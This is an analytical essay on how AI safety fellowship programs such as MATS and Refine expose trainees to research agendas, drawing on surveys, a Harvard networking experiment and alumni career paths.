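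MATS decided to revise the readings, give the facilitators more guidance and hold more of the sessions early. It also decided to make the discussions opt-in, so that they wouldn't take up the time of trainees who were unlikely to benefit. But trainees who skip the discussions could include some who settled on an agenda without reading anything on the list, and they would lose more than those who had already read all of it.

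### How much did trainees learn about other agendas?

The 1.93-point gain in breadth over the winter program is based on trainees' ratings of how well they understood the agendas of major alignment organizations. The scale ran from 1, "complete novice", to 10, which meant that the trainee could talk to a researcher from any of these organizations and pass an "Ideological Turing Test", with the researcher considering them fluent in the organization's agenda.

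This is a good, demanding standard, because a trainee who can explain an agenda to its own researchers' satisfaction probably understands why they believe in it. But trainees only estimated how well they would meet it. MATS also defined only the two ends of the scale, though it described five levels for research taste. A trainee who moved from 4 to 6 might have learned one new agenda thoroughly or learned only the vocabulary of several. Since the question was about major organizations, the answers might not reflect knowledge of an agenda that only a few independent researchers pursue.

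Trainees could not see their first answers when they gave their second, so some of the change in scores is noise. Some scores fell, and Rocket and colleagues suggested that those trainees might have learned how little they had known at the start. Halfway through, mentors gave their trainees an average of 6.9 for breadth, the lowest of the four abilities they rated. Mentors tended to rate trainees higher than the trainees rated themselves, but a mentor who works on one agenda may not be a good judge of whether someone understands the others.

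The previous round offers a comparison, though not a clean one:

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees in the research phase | 60 | 63 |
| Guest seminars | 23 | 12 |
| Group discussions | Four sessions of an alignment course before research began | Seven strategy discussions during the research |
| Attendance at discussions | About 25% went to none and 15% to all four | The median trainee went to four of seven |
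| Average gain in self-rated breadth | 1.75 | 1.93 |

Trainees gained slightly more in the winter round, which had half as many seminars. However, the summer 2023 trainees gave their first rating just after the alignment course, so their starting score already reflected anything they had learned from it. Most winter trainees had no such course beforehand, and their discussions took place between the two ratings, so the winter gain could be higher even if trainees learned less overall. Neither round had a comparison group, and ten weeks of living among alignment researchers would presumably have taught trainees something without any seminars.

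Two trainees in the summer round rated themselves a point lower at the end. One former trainee thought the drop might be real, because MATS had led them to concentrate on a few areas and read less about the rest. Alternatively, people may have forgotten parts of a fast-paced course within two months. Either way, knowledge of other agendas can fade while a trainee works on one, so a single introductory week may not be enough.

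### Lightning talks and a common symposium

Trainees can also learn about other agendas from one another's results. MATS held weekly lightning talks in both rounds, and in summer 2023 these were informal five-minute presentations. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes similar talks and trainee-led discussion groups, and reports that former trainees said connections with peers had the largest impact on them years later. In five minutes, a trainee can explain what they are trying and why it isn't working yet, and listeners can ask more about it over dinner.

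The symposium gives each project more time, but it comes at the end, when trainees cannot change projects without starting again. In winter 2023-24, trainees gave ten-minute talks over two days. MATS had previously fitted the talks into one day by running two rooms at once, and it added the second day partly so that people would not have to choose between talks. Interpretability talks filled the whole first day, which made it easy to attend all of them or skip them all.

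The average talk received 15 evaluations from an audience that included staff, former trainees and outside researchers as well as the cohort. At most about a quarter of the trainees could therefore have evaluated a typical talk, though some people no doubt listened without grading. That week MATS also held "PowerPoint Karaoke", in which trainees presented someone else's slides. This may have been the program's closest equivalent to a real Ideological Turing Test.

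As a program grows, it also becomes harder for trainees to hear about everyone's work at a shared symposium. If each of the 120 trainees in the summer 2026 round had given a ten-minute talk, the talks alone would have taken 20 hours. Posters, which MATS was using by summer 2025, solve the scheduling problem, but visitors choose which ones to stop at and may miss the others.

### What a 90-minute meeting can do

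Another program brings AI safety researchers to Cambridge for one week. Its organizers accept that a week cannot match something like the MATS extension, but hope participants will start longer collaborations with people they would not otherwise have met.

The best evidence on this comes from a 2012 experiment at Harvard Medical School, which Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) first analyzed in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. The school offered $50,000 grants for new uses of medical imaging and required applicants to attend one of three evening events. The 402 participants went to randomly assigned rooms of about 30 to 40 people. Each participant had a standard poster describing a medical problem that imaging might help with. For 45 minutes half the room stood by their posters while the other half walked around, and then they swapped.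 Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people in different rooms differed mainly in whom they had met.

Pairs of researchers who sat in the same room were 75% more likely to later apply for a grant together than pairs who attended on the same night but sat in different rooms (0.28% versus 0.16%). The difference was significant at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the statistical model. Of the roughly 7,000 pairs the organizers put in the same room, 19 applied together, about eight more than would have been expected without the meeting.

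The effect was strongest for pairs who worked in the same clinical area. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant effect from coming on the same night or having neighboring posters. For a training program, this suggests that a large mixer may do little, while sessions in smaller rooms where everyone has to present something may do more. MATS saw a similar pattern in its networking events. Trainees were less satisfied with a lunch at FAR Labs, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, because there were too many trainees for the number of people who worked there.

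In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues tracked the publications of 306 of the same participants from 2013 to 2018. Because this was the same experiment, their results are not an independent confirmation. The participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face for at least a minute. People who choose to talk may already have more in common, so Lane and colleagues used the random room assignments to estimate the effect of the conversations.

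The study measured knowledge transfer between two scientists using the subject keywords that librarians and algorithms attach to medical papers. A keyword counted as transferred if only one scientist had used it before the event and the other used it afterwards. On average, being in the same room had no clear effect on transferred keywords, joint papers or citations. Gains appeared only among people who already had some, but not too much, in common.

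For pairs who had shared 3 to 11 keywords before the event, a conversation raised the proportion of transferred keywords from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six new keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper has. Pairs with fewer or more shared keywords showed no clear gain. A conversation between people in partly overlapping clinical fields led to an estimated 1.2 additional joint papers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6, and fewer than 2% of pairs were in this group. Same-field pairs who talked wrote fewer papers together and cited each other less. The model predicts a negative number of citations for these pairs, which is impossible, so the exact sizes of these effects should be treated with caution.

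Neither study measured whether anyone adopted a new agenda. A scientist can write a paper with someone from another field, or start using six of their keywords, and still work on the same problem as before. The closest result comes from Lane and colleagues, who found that 21% of same-room pairs published in advanced imaging journals, compared with 6% of pairs from different rooms. This looks like a change in research direction, but the event was about imaging, everyone there had already shown an interest in it, and there was grant money for pursuing it.

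Most of the Harvard participants were also established faculty members. Trainees may be easier to influence, but they also have a mentor expecting results by week 10. The Harvard participants needed at least one partner to apply for a grant, while a trainee who already has a project and a team has no such practical reason to look for one.

If the pattern carries over, mixed groups would work best for neighboring agendas. An interpretability trainee and an AI control trainee both work with language models and would probably learn something useful from each other in an hour. An interpretability trainee and someone trying to define agency mathematically may have too little in common. This would put agent foundations at a disadvantage, since it has few trainees and relatively few neighboring agendas. Some shared reading beforehand, or more than one conversation, might help such pairs.

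### Who turns up

Optional events mostly reach people who are already curious. Suppose that a third of trainees enjoy discussing other agendas and rate each session 8, while the rest would rather be working and rate it 5. If everyone attends, the average rating is 6. If the program makes the sessions optional and only the enthusiasts keep coming, the average rises to 8, even though two thirds of the cohort no longer hear about other agendas.

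When sessions are mandatory, trainees may attend but spend the time thinking about their own work. In summer 2023, many mentors assigned their own reading, and some told trainees to give the general alignment course a low priority. A trainee who needs her mentor's endorsement for an extension is unlikely to ignore that advice for the sake of a discussion group.

Holding the sessions early, as MATS planned, avoids the worst deadline pressure and reaches trainees while they are still choosing a project. An interpretability trainee who hears a good objection in week 1 can design her experiment to answer it, but by week 7 she can do little more than mention it in her write-up.

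Talks and discussions could affect a newcomer's choice of agenda more if she heard them before ranking streams, because by week 1 she has already joined one, such as an interpretability stream. About 600 applicants reached the ranking stage for the summer 2026 round, which is far too many for small discussion groups. But mentors with opposing views could record a debate for all of them to watch. Applicants would have no project to neglect and a strong reason to pay attention, because they were about to choose a stream.

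## Starting without a mentor's agenda: scoping phases and the Refine experiment

A recorded debate could help applicants choose among the agendas that mentors already offer. A scoping phase postpones that choice until the trainee has formed her own view of what makes alignment hard. She might start by asking how a dangerous system could get past its developers, whereas in an interpretability stream she would ask what is worth knowing about the inside of a network. She could end up with a question about networks, regulation, or something that no stream covers.

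### How much a program leaves open

The research plan that MATS requires is the most limited kind of scoping, because trainees write it after they have joined a stream. In summer 2024 the plan was about two to five pages long and was supposed to take 5 to 8 hours, according to MATS's *Research Plan* (2024). As in the previous round, trainees described the risk that concerned them (the threat model), how their project might reduce it (the theory of change), and the work they planned. They chose and justified the project in consultation with their mentor, whose assessment still counted most for admission to the extension.

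The plan was worth 100 points: 20 for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change, and 40 for activities that were specific, realistic and scheduled. A trainee could get full marks without considering any other agenda. She had to justify her choice of project, but because the agenda was already settled, she would most naturally compare it with other projects her mentor might have supervised.

MATS also modeled the plan on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for AI safety work, and wanted trainees to practice explaining their research in a way that appeals to funders. This is useful for someone who may need a grant within months, but trainees are practicing how to defend a project rather than how to choose one. MATS described the summer 2025 plan to applicants as having the same three parts.

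Some streams also leave the project open. In one autumn 2026 stream on the MATS list, the mentors offered a short list of projects and met trainees to discuss which suited them best. Neel Nanda's stream allows much more time to explore. About 32 candidates for summer 2026 were to spend five weeks in an online exploration phase, from February 2 to March 6, before he chose some of them for the main program (DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025)). But they explore under a mentor they have already chosen, while competing for his places. A candidate who learns in week 4 that she would rather work on agent foundations has found out something valuable, but she has probably lost her chance of a place.

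AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, lets some participants bring their own agenda. For its January to April 2026 round, it invited people with some research experience to propose projects, and offered to help those it accepted turn their ideas into plans. These project leads then chose their own team members. Everyone else joins a project that a lead has already defined, much as they would in a mentor's stream.

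Refine, a program Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture, went furthest in starting newcomers without a mentor's agenda. Its participants had no topic mentors, and their main task for three months was to come up with their own research directions.

### Twelve weeks without a topic mentor

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it, including participants' stipends, travel and housing. Shimi modeled it on startup incubators, which help founders develop their own ideas.

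Conjecture published the selection criteria in order of priority. The first was being "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase the investor Paul Graham had used for good startup founders. The second was access to weird and different ideas. The last was understanding the alignment problem, since Shimi assumed that anyone who applied would know the basics. He also rejected the idea that newcomers must know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.

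He chose five people: Paul Bricman, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Chin Ze Shen. Two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia.

Before the program, a reading group covered five posts by researchers with different views of the problem. Andrew Critch wrote about disasters involving many AI systems, and John Wentworth wrote about the case for agent foundations. Evan Hubinger asked how anyone could become confident that a machine learning system is safe. Paul Christiano described his research method, and Nate Soares argued that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does.

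The first week covered the history and philosophy of science. One theme was "productive mistakes", approaches that fail as solutions but teach researchers something they need to know. Another was the case for pluralism, or pursuing several approaches at once. The second week covered the epistemology of alignment, or how researchers can gain knowledge about the problem. It included a map of existing conceptual research and Shimi's account of the central difficulty, which he called "unbounded atomic optimization". The term means, roughly, that an AI system might change the world by an unknown amount, in a way that nobody could interrupt.

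For the remaining ten weeks, participants proposed ideas and discussed with Shimi what each one assumed, what was interesting about it, and where it failed. If they saw a way to improve or extend an idea, they pursued the directions the discussion had opened up. If it was irrelevant, a low priority or a dead end, they wrote it up and started on another.

*Refine*, by Ruby and Bagiński, indexes posts from the program, including one by Bricman on testing alignment proposals against scenarios of what could go wrong. For an idea like Bricman's, the cycle might begin with the assumption that someone can list the important scenarios in advance. If nobody can, the participant could drop the idea or instead study which kinds of scenario people tend to miss.

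Participants published their work on set days. On the third, Shimi was still mainly pushing them to generate and revise ideas, and he planned to focus in October on making the work easier to follow (*Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*). One participant was trying out a research support role by then and did not write a post.

Shimi, the only mentor, was a generalist and was not recruiting for an agenda of his own. People who start out alone in alignment get very little feedback, and a generalist could provide it without taking much time from the few experienced conceptual researchers. He worried that constant judgment would wear down people with unproven ideas, so he planned to evaluate participants only at selection and after the program. Five outside researchers had agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them: Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana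 Kumar, Hubinger and Wentworth.

### None out of five

Refine aimed to produce conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". A few weeks after the program ended, Shimi scored it zero out of five on this goal in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

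Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and they all said in an exit survey that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but others were critical. Shimi did not report the five evaluators' individual judgments, so outsiders cannot check how excited each one was.

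Shimi blamed himself for not pursuing the goal hard enough, starting with where he advertised. He had used websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supply much of the field. A linguist or sociologist would probably never have seen the announcement. Some recruiters now advertise more widely. For example, the notice about Nanda's exploration phase went out on DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms. Shimi noted that even PIBBSS, which had assembled a more varied cohort, had trouble reaching people in the fields furthest from alignment.

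He also thought he should have selected more strongly for four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment immediately, being able to handle the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these, but each had at least one to work on. None of the four traits involves seeing the problem in an unusual way, so selecting more strongly for them might have produced more independent researchers without making their agendas any more different.

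His third criticism was that the program should have included a broad tour of current research, explicit exercises such as building a theory of change, and early attempts by participants to attack existing models of alignment. He had planned to spend the first month on different approaches and their assumptions, but Refine had only two introductory weeks.

The proposed remedy, a tour of current research, conflicts with part of the reason for Refine. Shimi wanted people to form ideas before they absorbed the field's usual assumptions, which a tour can pass on. But participants who don't know the existing work can spend weeks reinventing it. Having them criticize each approach as they learn about it may be a reasonable compromise, because it is hard to defer to an agenda while listing its flaws.

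Shimi also came to doubt the goal. He now thought that training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation of researchers. That might make sense if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he was leading a team at Conjecture that worked on that question. He also considered most field-builders he knew better at field-building than he was. He planned no second cohort. A program with one generalist mentor saves other researchers' time, but it is likely to end when that mentor finds work they consider more valuable.

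In a 2024 forum discussion, one commenter called it a bit harsh to score Refine zero out of five by counting only genuinely new directions. The commenter thought that even a program that did everything right would rarely produce these, and that most of its successes would be variations on existing approaches. By that standard, two of the five had succeeded by the end. The commenter agreed that three months was clearly too short, but warned that a longer program might hold back people who would do better elsewhere. Someone else suggested judging Refine by whether established researchers thought participants were well on their way to promising new directions.

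The small number of participants matters as much as the standard when interpreting Refine's result. If one in ten people like these could create a radically different agenda in three months, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A program would need 29 participants to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Refine's result is therefore only weak evidence against a success rate of one in ten. It is good evidence against a rate of one half, because five participants would then all fail only 3% of the time.

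Refine also had no baseline. A commenter on *What I Learned Running Refine* asked whether MATS or similar programs had statistics on the conceptual researchers they produced, and Shimi knew of none. If one in a hundred apprenticeship participants produces a new agenda, a program with an open start could have several times that success rate and still look like a failure in a cohort of five.

### What the five did next

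Leake came closest to what Shimi had wanted. According to her Alignment Forum profile, she became co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations. Orthogonal said its two main tasks are to write down a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI system pursued it, and to design a system that takes such a goal and acts on it. Leake therefore had an agenda and an organization to pursue it. It is debatable whether the agenda is radically different, since Orthogonal's announcement called its approach a "flavor of agent foundations", a line of research that existed well before Refine.

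Gietelink Oldenziel joined the core team of Timaeus and handled strategy and outreach. Timaeus began planning in June 2023 and works on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how such models learn. The agenda was new when Timaeus launched, and arguably further from existing work than anything at the end of Refine. But Gietelink Oldenziel was one of several people behind it, and *Applying to MATS* lists Timaeus among the initiatives that came out of MATS. Refine and MATS could therefore both claim some credit for Timaeus, even though they used opposite methods.

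The other three moved into areas that already had names. By December 2023 Bricman was at the company Straumli AI, working on how to test whether language models have dangerous knowledge, for example about bioterrorism. Public tests normally include the correct answers, but publishing them would be dangerous in this case. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed scrambling the correct answers with a one-way function, so that people could check a model's answer without being able to read the right one. This work belongs to evaluations, one of the larger areas at MATS.

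Chin became a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, which turns research into text for technical standards, including ones that support the European Union's AI Act. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Chin Ze Shen* also lists him as a research affiliate who studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how well existing standards would prevent it. Linsefors, a Refine participant, went into field-building and in 2024 posted an invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp, another program in which people propose their own projects.

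This makes the verdict on Refine's participants look too pessimistic, though it doesn't change the verdict on what Refine achieved in three months. At least a year later, one participant led an organization with its own agenda and another had helped to launch a new one, so a generous count would be two out of five. Shimi's prediction that most or all of them would make relevant contributions seems to have been right.

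Refine's contribution is much harder to judge. Two of the five knew the field well beforehand, and Shimi had chosen all of them partly for their resourcefulness. People like that might have founded organizations anyway. The five ended up in five kinds of work, while nearly half of the MATS trainees in winter 2023-24 were working on interpretability. But Shimi had also looked for people with unusual ideas, so they may have been just as different from one another when they arrived.

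### Can a scoping phase be neutral?

A trainee without a topic mentor still reads material someone else chose, gets feedback from someone, and eventually has to convince someone that the work is good. Each of these people has a view of the problem. Shimi was open about this influence. According to Conjecture, Refine's first two weeks were supposed to "bias" participants "towards the core questions" while leaving plenty of room for innovation.

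The bias is easy to see in who took part. Shimi wanted more researchers like Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes, and all five had a role in the program. Christiano wrote a preliminary reading, Kosoy and Byrnes served as evaluators, and Wentworth and Hubinger did both. Someone with a radically different agenda would have had to impress people who had spent years on other ones. These researchers disagree a good deal, which helps, but they probably agree on many things that a sociologist would question.

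Chin's experience shows how quickly such influence can work. He had spent more than a decade as an engineer in the oil and gas industry, where safety work means identifying specific ways things can fail, estimating how likely they are, and limiting the damage. After the first week of readings and discussions, he wrote that this way of thinking might have kept him from grasping the alignment problem, and that it had helped to start imagining advanced AI as an agent that wants things and tries hard to get them. He may simply have understood an argument he had missed before. But Refine was looking for unfamiliar ways of thinking about alignment, and Chin was soon describing his own as a possible handicap.

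He didn't give it up, though. During the program he explored what AI safety could learn from engineering safety, and his later work on threat models and standards looks closer to his old profession than to anything on the reading list. A strong background in another field may do more than any feature of a program to keep people from absorbing a new set of assumptions.

When one generalist supervises everyone, even a few strong assumptions reach the whole cohort, whereas ten mentors would pass on ten sets of assumptions. Refine's participants all learned Shimi's account of what makes alignment hard, and he helped each of them decide which ideas to drop. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote, perhaps half jokingly, that he found blog posts hard to write because his inner critic was too loud and Adam Shimi's voice was powerful too.

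On the other hand, a mentor needs some view of the problem to tell a participant that an idea is irrelevant to it. Without one, participants would get almost no feedback, like people who start alone. A scoping phase can still leave more open than a stream does. In a typical stream, the mentor has settled both the problem and the methods. Shimi had opinions about which problem participants should solve, but he didn't tell them whether to look inside networks, build monitors or prove theorems.

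A program could reduce the bias further by hiring two generalist mentors who disagree about what makes alignment hard. If one mentor wanted a participant to drop an idea, the participant could take it to the other. The program could also ask someone from outside alignment, such as a sociologist, to help judge the results, although they might be excited by work that is irrelevant to AI. Generalist mentors are hard to find because someone who understands many agendas well enough to criticize them usually has one of their own.

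The same objection applies to research plans. For summer 2024, MATS suggested eight readings on threat models and risk factors, most of them about AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. A trainee mainly worried about how governments will use AI would have found fewer relevant readings. MATS didn't require anyone to adopt these threat models, but someone with 5 to 8 hours to write a plan is unlikely to develop their own threat model from scratch.

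### Freedom at the beginning or at the end

MATS may once have been closer to Refine. In a comment on *What I Learned Running Refine*, a participant in the 2021-22 MATS pilot remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later rounds, which were closer to apprenticeships. The participant had found this helpful at the time, but wasn't sure that MATS had ever intended it. This is only one person's memory of the round. If it is accurate, the pilot may have been more open-ended because the program was small and new and had not yet settled on a method.

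Shimi hoped that parts of Refine would survive at MATS. He said he had given the MATS organizers material on productive mistakes and a reading list in the history of science, which they were supposed to use in a future round. The main omission he expected at MATS was outreach to very different kinds of people, though he thought PIBBSS might manage it.

MATS trainees now develop research directions with their mentors, "with increasing independence throughout the program" (*Summer 2025*). Those who continue into the extension do independent research with a mentor's support. This order would help someone like the Refine participant who wanted to learn more before starting, because she would gain skills first and choose a question later, when she could better judge which ones she could answer.

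Whether this is the right order depends on how long a mentor's influence lasts. If trainees can set aside their first agenda after a year, they lose little by starting with an apprenticeship, and they gain a much better idea of what research involves. If Shimi was right that early training shapes how people see the problem, the freedom to choose their own agenda may come too late, because the questions that occur to them will be the kind their mentor would ask. We can't tell from Refine which is true, because nobody followed a similar group who had begun as apprentices.

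AI Safety Camp reported that projects from its January to April 2025 round had led to published papers, community resources, grants for further research, and full-time AI safety work for some team members. The topics varied widely, and one team worked on expanding PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. But project leads apply with an idea already in mind, so these results are better evidence that the camp helps people carry out their ideas than that it helps them find ideas.

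The newest attempt is a residency that MATS launched in August 2026 for up to 30 researchers a year. It lasts 6 to 24 months, so even the shortest residency is twice as long as Refine. One of its three tracks, Incubation, is for people founding a new research agenda or an organization to pursue one, and MATS tells anyone who wants to join or extend an existing agenda not to apply for that track. Applications closed on October 31, and MATS planned to interview shortlisted applicants or give them paid work tests in the first week of December. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

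Refine was short, and some of its participants weren't ready for independent research. The residency addresses both weaknesses, partly by excluding newcomers, because MATS wants experienced researchers with a substantial body of work. They can come from other fields, where they may have learned to think quite differently about the problem. A newcomer without such a body of work would first have to build one, most likely on a mentor's agenda.

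## What trainees work on afterwards

If most newcomers start on a mentor's agenda and almost all of them stay on it, the stream a trainee joins could decide what she works on for much of her career. The agendas trainees meet during a program may make little difference if almost everyone later moves on. *Later agenda* here means the agenda a person pursues at least a year after the program.

Surveys and career records of several hundred alumni of mentored programs show where they work, what they have published and what they think they gained. No published results compare the agenda alumni trained on with the one they pursue now.

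### What MATS asked in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Of the alumni who answered the survey, 78% were still in the field, but about 85 people didn't answer. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if all of those people had left, to 90%, if none had. People who have left are probably less likely to fill in a survey from their old program, so the true share was probably below 78%.

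The survey's answer options limit what it shows about later agendas more than its response rate does. An interpretability trainee who switched to AI control and one who stayed in interpretability would both have ticked "working/interning on AI alignment/control". The options also fit some people badly. For example, three alumni chose the one for AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), but their own descriptions of their work, which MATS published, show that one of them was working on startups meant to boost AI safety.

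MATS also asked alumni about their career plans and told them to spend no more than a few minutes on the answer. Many were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work. Interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those continuing with research. Interpretability trainees may have stayed in the area, or people from other streams may have moved into it as it became popular. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which stream each person came from.

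Individual answers were mixed. One respondent had gone to graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research that began at MATS. Another was trying to turn an idea from the program into a PhD project at Imperial College London, and a third had been in steady contact with their mentor for almost two years. But one had become a postdoc working on topics outside alignment, and another was thinking about moving into governance because so few people there had technical experience.

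The answers closest to a comparison came when MATS asked whether the program had made any outcome worse. One person said that without MATS they would probably have spent more time learning to code, but would also have spent some time on agent foundations. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all, and weren't sure that going into it was an improvement. MATS seems to have changed what these two people worked on, but neither explained which part of the program had this effect.

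Some alumni described meeting several agendas. One said that meeting many researchers, who later asked for comments on drafts or discussed future work, had led to "more well-developed takes on many agendas". Another said the greatest benefit was a better picture of the field, absorbed from seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties, and found it hard to say who deserved the credit. These accounts are good evidence that trainees can encounter more agendas without a second formal mentor. They don't show whether either person changed direction, and learning about other agendas may make someone more convinced of their own.

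### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The results appear in the same unsigned analysis that examined how MATS selects trainees. It gives no response rate and includes a caveat that respondents were mostly engaged and successful. Its detailed figures cover 106 of them, from summer 2023 onward.

Many of these people had finished too recently to have a later agenda. For 63 of the 106, the latest round was winter 2024-25, summer 2025 or an extension of either, so less than a year had passed since their main program. Some may still have been working on the project they started with their mentor. Only 40% of the summer 2025 group, and 33% of those in its extension, reported any publication since MATS.

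The employment figures are also hard to believe. In the group from the summer 2025 extension, 94% are listed as working for an AI safety organization and 100% for a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Across all 106 people, the frontier share is about 81%. The overlap is too large to come only from safety teams at frontier labs, which might count as both. The written summary also gives a lower range for safety organizations than the table does. Someone may have coded the employers wrongly. These figures would be a poor basis for guessing who had changed agendas, even if employers corresponded closely to agendas.

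MATS also asked respondents how the program had helped them. They chose improved research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. (The written summary says skills came up less often than connections and credentials, which contradicts these counts.) Six respondents chose "Other", the only reported option under which someone could have recorded a change of mind about what to work on.

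The mentor's reference is one reason to expect trainees to stay on their mentor's agenda. It probably helps most with employers who know the mentor's work, and many of those will work on the same agenda. A trainee who wants to switch agendas can still use the reference, but a control researcher's praise for her monitoring experiments may mean less to someone hiring for agent foundations.

### Jobs and agendas

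People can also change agendas because of who is hiring. When MATS followed up with trainees from its spring 2024 extension within about five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 6% worked at technical safety organizations, and 17% had not found employment as of December 2024. The percentages fit a group of about 18, so each person accounts for several percentage points.

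Most of the group had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. A trainee who hoped to do interpretability at a frontier lab might have stayed in interpretability as an independent researcher, or taken whatever safety job she could get. In the 2024 survey, one person had been applying for years to any AI safety position that fitted their constraints. The work that person ends up doing will be weak evidence of what they learned from a mentor or a seminar.

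The newest figures come from MATS's home page in autumn 2026, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, which reported that more than 527 researchers had trained there and that 80% of alumni were working in alignment, transparency or security. Funders want figures like this because they suggest that the training wasn't wasted, but the 80% doesn't measure how many alumni stayed on their first mentor's agenda.

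Most of the interventions are also too recent to judge by what trainees work on afterwards. Everyone in the 2024 survey had finished before MATS set up its panel of advisors for choosing mentors. The pooled stream with a pitch week ran in summer 2026, so its trainees won't reach the one-year mark until about August 2027. Comparing earlier rounds would show little about the interventions' effects, because MATS changed several things between rounds and the available jobs changed too.

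### Second fellowships

Christopher Clay reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and PIBBSS. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About 12% had done one before and 11% had done one after.

Looking people up avoids bias from who answers a survey, but it misses anything they leave off their profiles. A second fellowship is a plausible sign of a second agenda, because it normally brings a new mentor. Of the 218 people from MATS, 15 (6.9%) went on to another fellowship, compared with 17 of the 84 (20.2%) from ERA. ERA's higher rate may only mean that people tend to do ERA at an earlier stage than the other fellowships, as Clay suggested.

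Most of the movement he found was between similar programs. The ten most strongly linked pairs of programs account for 77 moves. Thirteen were between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research program, and another 13 were between GovAI and ERA. Only four were between MATS and Talos, a governance program, and six were between MATS and ERA, which has both technical and governance fellows. So at most ten of the 77 moves were clearly between a mainly technical program and one with a substantial governance side.

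Clay's counts don't show whether people changed agendas, even between similar programs. Someone who studied interpretability at SPAR and AI control at MATS would be counted the same as someone who worked on interpretability at both. Clay offered to share the raw data on request, so somebody could add each person's stream and current topic, though they would need clear rules for the labels. Just to decide who still worked in AI safety, Clay had used AI tools and his own quick judgment, and one commenter was surprised at how high that share was.

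### Who stays and who leaves

Mentors and organizers have informal impressions of what trainees want to work on afterwards. Neel Nanda, who has supervised many MATS trainees in interpretability, wrote in 2024 that they often, but not always, want to keep working in the field of their MATS project. Ryan Kidd thought selection might explain why trainees preferred to continue their current agenda. He also found them generally open to jobs at evaluation organizations or government institutes.

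Both are in a good position to know, though Nanda mainly sees people who chose interpretability, and Kidd was describing what trainees wanted during the program rather than what they did later. Akash, the commenter from AI policy, pointed out that people may want to join a large company because they like its research, but they may also choose that research because they want to join the company. In the second case, the job a trainee hopes to get determines her agenda at MATS, and if she gets it, her mentor will appear to have had a lasting influence.

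The clearest documented case of a trainee leaving a mentor's topic is Jesse Hoogland. He spent winter 2022-23 and the extension in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI where, according to MATS, he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train. He then helped organize two conferences, one on singular learning theory and alignment and one on developmental interpretability. The developmental interpretability agenda came out of these conferences. Hoogland now directs Timaeus, the organization that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel joined after Refine.

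Hoogland calls MATS the inflection point in his career and describes the two months in person as the most impactful he had been part of. He doesn't credit a seminar, a second mentor or a housemate with his change of subject. The agenda he left for didn't exist yet, so recruiting more mentors could not have introduced him to it, though a program with time and people to talk to may have helped him invent it.

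Thomas Larsen worked with John Wentworth in summer 2022 and Nate Soares the following winter, and wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety during that period. He continued at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, left to found an advocacy organization, the Center for AI Policy, and now does research at the AI Futures Project. He says that without MATS he would have been learning infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how agents learn, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He credits MATS with a much deeper understanding of the problem. Of all the published cases, this one looks most like what advocates of breadth hope for, since he had two mentors, surveyed the field and then chose something else. But many people entered AI policy in those years, including plenty who had not surveyed the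 field, so the breadth of his training may not explain his move.

Marius Hobbhahn, another of Hubinger's trainees, wrote about interpretability during the program and went on to lead Apollo Research. He says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS, because he could learn what everyone else was working on and watch their progress before committing to anything. This strongly supports mixing trainees across streams, though he was explaining how the founders came to know and trust one another rather than why they chose their research.

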